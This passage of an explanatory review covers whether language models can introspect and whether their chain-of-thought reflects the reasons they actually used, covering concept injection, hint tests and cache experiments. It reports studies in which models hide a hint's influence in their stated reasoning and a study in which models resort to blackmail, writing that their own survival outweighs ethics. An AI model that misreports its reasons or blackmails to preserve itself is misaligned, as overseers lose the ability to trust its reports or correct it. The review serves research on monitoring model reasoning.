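A stricter experiment would require both at once. The experimenter could inject "bread" at one sentence and "justice" at another, stop injecting, and then ask the model which concept was injected at the first sentence. To answer, the model would have to connect each concept with the place where it occurred, as in case (c). Lingering traces of the two concepts would not be enough.

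### A general bias towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to agree with anything. Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts of less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers. Answers to questions that invite mistakes, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, compared with 39.1 for the question about injection when the model was given the document on introspection. In some other conditions, answers to the confusing questions shifted more.

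The bias could also be limited to strange questions about experiments. Lederman and Mahowald used the same kind of set-up to ask Qwen3-235B whether it could feel hands. With an injection at layer 30, 29 per cent of its coherent answers were yes. When they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, 16.3 per cent were yes. Both rates are lower than those for injected thoughts at the same layer, but they suggest that part of the ordinary detection rate comes from a tendency to accept odd claims.

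Macar and colleagues offer evidence against the simplest form of bias, in which some vectors happen to make the answer "yes" more likely. Reversing such a vector should make "yes" less likely. For each of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, they injected the difference between the two concepts' vectors in both directions. The model detected the injection in both directions for 23.3 per cent of pairs. Zou and colleagues' task avoids the problem because a bias towards "yes" does not help a model choose among ten positions.

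### Odd text and odd states

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Lindsey's trials can't show whether a model detects that a researcher altered its activations or only that something is unusual, because the two were always true together. They added trials in which they altered only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish altered prompts from altered activations.

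In the experiments that use the same text as the control trials, a model cannot be inferring the injection from odd text. Zou and colleagues also replaced one of the ten words with the name of the concept, without injecting anything, and the models picked out the replaced word in only 1 to 11 per cent of trials. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add that a strange prompt also changes the model's internal states. A model that confuses a strange prompt with an injection may have access to those states but be wrong about what caused them.

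This answers the claim that models only read their text, but Singh and colleagues also want evidence that the model represents its own state *as* a state. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length would be accurate, and its reports would depend on its internal state, but it would not be monitoring itself in this stronger sense. Zou and colleagues respond that their models do not translate a disturbance directly into an answer. When they reset the heads that control whether to report, information about the position was not enough to restore normal reporting. This shows an intermediate stage, but an alarm can also have two stages, so the finding doesn't settle whether the model represents its state as Singh and colleagues require.

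### Does introspection need a subject?

The philosopher Daria Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that language models could not introspect even if their reports were reliable. Introspection gives a subject knowledge of its own mental states, so it requires a subject that persists through the process. In her view, a language model only creates the appearance of one. She cites Jonathan Birch's observation that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, which may run in a different data centre from the last. On this view, a model's talk about itself is like a fictional character's diary, which can be full of self-examination even though the character doesn't exist.

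Stored states do link the steps, however. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, an event in the first turn affected a report in the second through those states alone. This is causal continuity, but Zakharova requires psychological continuity of the kind a person has. She can therefore accept the results and call them functional self-monitoring. In her view, calling this introspection makes the concept too broad, because many systems that monitor and regulate themselves clearly do not introspect.

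Another of Zakharova's arguments is easier to test. According to the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, people who introspect cannot be mistaken about *whose* state they have identified. Someone who feels a pain may be wrong about its cause, but not about who is feeling it. Zakharova claims that a model's reports can be mistaken in this way because they are based on public text, which could equally support a judgement about another system. Her main example is Comșa and Shanahan's temperature task, where the model may simply be inferring its answer from its past behaviour.

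That premise fails for concept injection, since the text contains no evidence of the injection. But Lederman and Mahowald's results support her conclusion in another way. They injected a concept into Qwen3-235B or Llama 3.1 405B, included another model's conversation in the prompt, and asked whether a researcher had injected a concept into that other model. For injections at many layers, the models answered yes about as often as when they were asked about themselves.

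At some early layers, Qwen said yes much more often about itself than about another model, and Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence that it had direct access to its own states. They lost confidence in that reading after testing the effect of prompt length. The prompt about the other model was longer, and when they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate fell to a similar level. When they used a short prompt about another model, Qwen said yes much more often than with the long one, though often still less than when asked about itself. Some of these answers may reflect the bias towards "yes". If others reflect detection, Qwen registers a disturbance in its own processing but doesn't reliably attribute it to itself.

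## What follows for checking whether stated reasons are the ones the model used?

People who want to know how a model reached an answer usually read the reasons it gives. The model may write them before the answer, as a chain of thought, or afterwards, when asked to explain.

Reasons written before the answer can influence it in two ways. Later steps may use the information the words express, or other information held in the cached states at the same positions. In the bill example, the model might write "let me go through the items again" and store 21 in the cached states for those words. The final sum would then depend on that sentence, but reading it wouldn't show why.

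An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced that answer, but it may still be accurate. The model may base the explanation on the internal states that produced the answer, or it may reconstruct the reasons from the transcript, as another reader could.

### Planting a hint

The most common test puts a hint in the prompt and checks whether the model's stated reasons include the hint's effect on its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that features of a prompt's format, such as worked examples that all have the same correct option, could change a model's answer while its explanation gave other reasons.

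Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran the test on three small models. One hint attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, another put it in the prompt's metadata, and a third marked it with black squares. They counted only cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one. For every combination of small model, question set and hint type, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of these cases. In two larger models, the figure was as low as 65 per cent on one question set.

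How often models acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the hint and on how the acknowledgements are scored. *Lie to Me* (2026) used a language model to judge the reasoning and found that models acknowledged 35.5 per cent of influential hints in the "consistency" category and 79.4 per cent in the "unethical" category. For hints that invited sycophancy, the same judge found acknowledgements in 53.9 per cent of cases, while an automated pipeline found them in 97.3 per cent. Zaman and Srivastava also used a language model as judge, and only 36 per cent of the acknowledgements it reported were real. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often use a hint without mentioning it when it states the answer plainly, but are more likely to mention a hint written as an equation.

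A careful test must also show that the hint caused the answer. *CRoS* (2026) uses wrong hints on questions that the model answers correctly without them, and makes the questions open-ended so that the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. As evidence, they sampled many answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90 per cent with 16 samples. But it rises with k whenever any sample mentions the hint. If 16 out of 128 samples mention it, the chance is 12.5 per cent for a single sample but about 90 per cent for at least one of 16. A user normally sees one sample, so the single-sample chance matters more for checking.

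### Cutting short and corrupting the reasoning

Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or replacing it with filler, then checked whether the answer changed. Later parts of the reasoning were often unnecessary for the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava applied the filler test to reasoning that had failed to mention a hint. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in up to 60 per cent of cases in the small models and up to 72 per cent in the larger ones. The models' answers therefore often depended on reasoning that the hint test had classed as unfaithful.

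In a more controlled experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had two Qwen models move files without touching locked ones. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had changed without giving its new state, so the model had to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8 per cent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one, compared with between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent with reasoning. Filler of the same length did not reproduce the benefit. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the model acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it.

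*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) used a similar swap to test whether models use their reasoning only as space for hidden computation. Replacing the reasoning with text of similar length from another question made the original answer less probable in every model. This rules out the extreme case where the words make no difference. However, reasoning about the wrong question could also disrupt the answer, so the drop does not show how much the original words contributed.

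Handwritten edits can also make a model's reasoning look less important than it is, because the model may ignore or correct a sentence it would never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this weakness in scenarios where models resort to blackmail. Inserting a handwritten sentence of doubt or ethical concern had little effect on the outcome, while sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

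The researchers also tested a stated motive. Before deciding on blackmail, some models wrote that their own survival took precedence over ethics. The researchers regenerated the reasoning from each such sentence onward, up to 100 times, and kept only the versions in which the idea never came back. Removing the idea barely changed the distribution of outcomes (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. So the stated concern for survival was probably not the reason for the blackmail.

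### Why editing the text cannot separate words from states

In all these tests, the model processes the edited text, so an edit changes the stored states as well as the words. Replacing the reasoning with dots removes both the words and their original states. If the answer then changes, it depended on something at those positions, but the test doesn't show whether the words expressed it.

Truncation doesn't change the entries before the cut, so an unchanged answer may come from the remaining words or from a conclusion the model had already stored alongside them. Li's order-cancellation experiments, in which models stored a decision that did not appear in the text, show that the second is possible.

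One kind of text edit provides a partial check. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a DeepSeek model had written after seeing a hint, but that never mentioned the hint, and placed it after the same question with the hint removed. For each of 40 questions, they added the reasoning one sentence at a time and sampled 100 continuations at each point. The share of hinted answers rose gradually as they added more. Some rise was inevitable, because every text they chose led to the hinted answer. But the model had recomputed the states without the hint, so the effect must have come from the words. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices. For example, "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30 per cent less often in hinted reasoning.

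Zaman and Srivastava put the same idea into two formulas. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint, c the reasoning written without the hint and c_h the reasoning written with it, and p_h the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = E[p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)]

indirect effect = E[p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)]

The test for the indirect effect changes only the words of the reasoning. For the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero in all three small models, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The test for the direct effect adds the hint and keeps the words of the reasoning the same. But adding the hint also changes the model's states at every word of the reasoning, so what looks like a direct effect may have passed through the reasoning.

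### One hint, three routes

Suppose a question has four options, and a model normally chooses C. The prompt then adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The model writes a paragraph of reasoning that doesn't mention the professor, and answers B. The hint could have reached the answer by three routes:

- **The words.** The hint changed what the model wrote, and what it wrote favours B.
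- **The states at the reasoning.** The model could attend to the hint while writing, so the entries for the paragraph may carry the suggestion of B even though its words don't.
- **The prompt.** When answering, the model attended to the entries for the hint itself, or to later parts of the prompt that had taken in information from it.

An experimenter can separate these routes by extending the two-by-two design for text and stored states:

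1. Cut the paragraph off before it states an answer. Otherwise the model could just copy the letter.
2. Write a neutral prompt in which the professor's sentence has the same number of tokens but suggests no answer.
3. Run the same paragraph after each prompt and keep both caches. The words and positions of the paragraph are now identical, but its stored states differ.
4. Combine the prompt entries from either cache with the paragraph entries from either cache. Have the model process "The answer is" and record the probability of B.

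The experimenter also needs a baseline, with reasoning that the model wrote after the neutral prompt. The percentages below are invented.

| Words of the reasoning | Prompt entries | Reasoning entries | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without the hint | Neutral | Neutral | 10 |
| Written with the hint | Neutral | Neutral | 55 |
| Written with the hint | Neutral | Hinted | 75 |
| Written with the hint | Hinted | Neutral | 60 |
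| Written with the hint | Hinted | Hinted | 80 |

The hint raises the probability of B by 70 points. The words account for 45 of these (55 − 10), the states at the reasoning for 20 (75 − 55) and the prompt for 5 (60 − 55). Someone who can edit only the text can measure the first, second and last rows, so they can find that the words contributed 45 points but cannot divide the other 25 between the reasoning's states and the prompt.

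Real results may not add up so neatly, because one route can strengthen or weaken another. The mixed caches are also unusual states, so the experimenter should check that the model still answers normally. A further test would keep the same paragraph but use a second hint that suggests option D. If the answer moves towards D when the paragraph's entries come from the run with that hint, those entries carry the suggested option rather than merely disturbing the model.

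In this example, the paragraph would be a partly reliable guide. The model did use the considerations it wrote down, but a reader would not learn that the professor had influenced which ones it chose, or that the states added another 20 points.

### What tests on hidden states have found

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, intervened on the states at the reasoning positions. In one layer at a time, they replaced these states with states from a run without reasoning and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell (D_r). They compared this with the fall after the same intervention at random other positions (D_c):

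score = max(0, D_r − D_c) / (D_r + D_c)

The score is 0 when the reasoning positions matter no more than the others. On multi-step questions, its average over the layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model trained to reason, and 0.0065 for Phi-4, which is nearly four times as large. It was 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B and 0 for Qwen3-4B.

These low scores do not prove that the models did not use their reasoning. As Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out, a model may read the reasoning in early layers and copy the relevant information to other positions, where a later intervention misses it. A high score would not show whether the model used the words or the states, because the replacement removes both. The results also need checking because two unrelated models, Phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, have the same values in every column, which suggests a copying error.

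A model's hidden states during reasoning can contain a correct answer when its written reasoning reaches a wrong one. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* took the state at a single token of a model's reasoning and inserted it at the end of a prompt that asked only for the answer. The model sometimes correctly answered a mathematics problem that its written reasoning had got wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same method and also includes states from reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

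In the original run, however, the model gave the wrong answer. The state held information that could help under a different prompt, but this does not show that the model used it. The passcode experiment in *MEMENTO* has the same limitation.

### Do models know which words influenced them?

An explanation given afterwards needs another kind of test, in which the experimenter keeps the transcript the same and changes the states behind the answer. Suppose a professor and a newspaper both recommend B. In one run, the experimenter blocks every position up to the answer from attending to the professor's recommendation, and in another, to the newspaper's. The words of the reasoning and answer are the same in both runs. The experimenter then restores full access and asks the model which source affected the answer.

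If the model names the same source in both runs, it is probably relying on the transcript. If it tends to name the source it had access to, its explanation draws on stored states. Both runs involve a disturbance, so a model could not pass the test just by detecting that something is odd.

In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgements with the measured influence of single words. They took reasoning that a model had written, deleted one earlier word and recomputed the probabilities for the next word. In one case, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4 to 8.5 per cent, so "significant", at 12.1 per cent, became the most likely word. The researchers called a deleted word a pivot if its deletion changed the top prediction and the next word the model had written was the top prediction before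 or after the deletion.

They then marked each pivot in the text and asked the same model whether deleting it would change the next word. The correct answer was always yes. On 100 questions from each of three test sets, two Qwen-3.5 models answered no for 31.3 to 79.7 per cent of pivots, and two Gemma-3 models for 10.7 to 46.4 per cent. Larger models were not consistently better.

In a second test, the researchers deleted single words from the prompt and measured the change in the average log-probability of the whole response. They then asked the models about words whose deletion changed this average by at least 0.1 nats per token. A change of 0.1 nats per token alters the probability of a 200-token response by a factor of about 500 million. Models denied the influence of 9.1 to 68.0 per cent of these words.

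The error rates alone don't show how well a model distinguishes words that matter from words that don't, because a model that always answered no would be wrong about every pivot. A pivot may also have only a small effect when two continuations are almost equally likely, as in the example with "and". In the second test, the model's instructions included the claim that common function words are almost always filler, which encouraged it to deny their influence. Deleting a word also means recomputing all the later states, so the measured influence combines the effects of words and states.

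GPT-5.6, Gemini-3.1 and human annotators largely agreed with the models' verdicts, although none of them had access to the models' internal states. Of 150 pivots that Qwen-3.5-4B had dismissed, humans considered 87 per cent superfluous to the reasoning. The models' verdicts seem to reflect whether a word *ought* to matter, which anyone can judge from the text, rather than whether it had affected the models' own processing.

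Jiang and colleagues also changed stored states directly. They found the most influential prompt word that the model had labelled irrelevant, set its keys and values to zero in every layer, and had the model answer again. Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 72.3 to 81.2 per cent. Removing the most influential word whatever its label lowered accuracy to 44.2 per cent, probably because that word was often a number needed to solve the problem. The model's labels were therefore useful for telling relevant words from irrelevant ones, but were a poor guide to what had influenced it. The gain doesn't measure a word's full influence, because the keys and values of later prompt words stayed the same.

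Mouseli and Moayedi found a related gap between what a model reports and how it acts. When Qwen3-8B did not reason first, its answers about whether a file was locked favoured the old value after a change. Its answers and actions also depended on different parts of the prompt, so a correct answer to "is this file locked?" is weak evidence of what the model relied on when it moved the file.

### The same reasoning with a compressed cache

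Ai, He and Guo (August 2026) show in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* how compressing the cache can affect a model's explanations. They had a model reason with its full cache and saved the text. They then replayed that text, compressed the cache entries for the reasoning and let the model write its final response. Ten of the compression methods they tested delete entries, and in the main experiments these kept only 256 tokens' worth. Another, KIVI, keeps every entry but stores the numbers less precisely.

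The researchers used a language model to judge whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was sound, and a human agreed with its judgements on 94.6 per cent of 400 outputs. They also inserted a false answer into the saved reasoning to see whether the model being tested kept its original answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent.

| Test and cache | Correct answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning | Answer unchanged after false claim |
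|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, full cache | 67.4 | 4.3 | 92.8 |
| Competition mathematics, KIVI | 67.4 | 4.5 | 90.7 |
| Competition mathematics, SnapKV | 50.0 | 65.5 | 61.6 |
| Graduate science, full cache | 57.7 | 42.3 | 95.9 |
| Graduate science, KIVI | 58.8 | 55.5 | 92.9 |
| Graduate science, LagKV | 57.9 | 90.2 | 81.5 |
| Medical calculation, full cache | 43.8 | 6.2 | 96.2 |
| Medical calculation, KIVI | 44.0 | 8.6 | 92.1 |
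| Medical calculation, LagKV | 41.5 | 13.4 | 65.5 |

SnapKV and LagKV delete entries from the cache. The saved reasoning was the same for every method, so the additional faults must have arisen in what the model wrote afterwards. In the mathematics problems, the model often still reached the right answer but could no longer reproduce a valid derivation. In 94 per cent of the faulty cases with SnapKV, the model started from the answer and built a justification around it, compared with 58 per cent of the much smaller number of faulty cases with the full cache.

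The result is similar among problems that the model solved correctly with both the full and the compressed cache. Where the reasoning had been sound with the full cache, it became faulty in 64.8 per cent of cases with SnapKV and 4.2 per cent with KIVI. So a model can reach a correct answer through a sound chain of thought and then give an explanation that doesn't follow it.

The study does not separate the effect of rereading a word from the effect of using anything else stored in its entry, because deleting the entry prevents both. The false-claim test is also hard to interpret, because the model's answers became less stable in general with SnapKV. Under that method, the model adopted the inserted answer in only 2.2 per cent of the mathematics trials, so most of the changed answers did not match the inserted one.

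The gap may be smaller in ordinary use. When the model also wrote its reasoning with a compressed cache, SnapKV's accuracy on 30 competition problems fell to 26.7 per cent, but none of the correct answers, of which there were only about eight, had faulty reasoning. Ai and colleagues describe their finding as behavioural and do not claim that the cache has separate parts for answers and justifications.

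### When the earlier reasoning is gone

If software removes the reasoning before the user asks for an explanation, the model has no direct access to it. The model also loses the original states of its answer, because software can reuse a cache only up to the first change in the text, as Li notes, and has to recompute the answer's entries without the reasoning. The model can reason about the question again and may arrive at the same reasons, but it would be reconstructing them.

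In 2025, Anthropic's service automatically removed earlier reasoning from the conversation that the model saw in later turns, according to the company's *Understanding the context window*. *Preserved thinking*, part of Anthropic's current documentation, says that for recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, earlier reasoning stays in context if the developer's program sends it back unchanged with the rest of the conversation.

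It can still disappear in several ways:

- The developer's program may leave it out.
- Someone may change an earlier message or instruction. The service then rejects the request or drops the affected reasoning, depending on a setting.
- The conversation may move to a model that can't read it. Opus 5.5, for example, cannot read reasoning from Fable 5.1.
- The conversation may move to another account. Reasoning from Fable 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one.

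The service's response lists any reasoning it has dropped, so a developer can check what the model had available.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in a version written for GPT-5.5, describes a conversation in which the service carries over the visible text from each step but discards the reasoning. When the model calls an outside tool, OpenAI recommends sending the reasoning back so that the model can continue from it. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenRouter's *ReasoningContext* lists a setting that makes reasoning available from either all turns or only the current one. Mouseli and Moayedi report that the standard templates for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove earlier reasoning by default.

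Even when the reasoning remains in context, a user may not be able to compare it with a later explanation. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, users never receive Claude's raw chain of thought. They can receive a summary, which a different model writes and Claude does not see. OpenAI also offers summaries in place of the raw reasoning. The summariser could drop something that was in the reasoning, so its absence from a summary is not enough to show that the reasoning left it out.

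Keeping old reasoning also has a drawback, because it can become outdated. In the file task, the earlier replies that stayed in the prompt often included short notes on which files were locked. Mouseli and Moayedi looked at 75 cases in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before a later event locked it. When the model acted without reasoning again, it moved the locked file in 31 cases if it could see its notes and in 10 if it could not. A model that uses old reasoning to explain an action might likewise repeat a reason that no longer applied when it acted.

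### What a checker may conclude

The same result can justify a strong conclusion about the words without justifying any conclusion about the states. The table shows what each kind of evidence supports.

| Evidence | Reasonable conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The model mentions a hint that changed its answer | It reported a real influence | Whether there were others |
| The model does not mention such a hint | Its stated reasons are incomplete | Whether it also used the reasons it gave |
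| The answer survives when the reasoning is cut short | The answer did not need the missing part | Whether the remaining words or their states settled it |
| The answer follows reasoning from another context | The words are enough to change the answer | How much the states added in the original run |
| With the same words, the answer follows swapped states | The states carry something the words do not express | Whether the model could report it |
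| With the same transcript, a later explanation follows changed states | The explanation draws on stored states | Whether it is true |
| An outside reader explains the answer equally well | There is no sign of special access | Whether the model has access it did not use |
| Software removed the reasoning before the explanation | The model reconstructed its reasons | Whether the reconstruction is right |

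Only people who can edit a model's cache can test the effects of swapping or changing its stored states, so Jiang and colleagues could not test closed commercial models. Outside checkers of those models can run tests only on text, and often see only a summary of the reasoning. They can show that a stated reason is incomplete or that the visible words affect the answer, but they would need the developer's help to establish that the words account for the whole answer.
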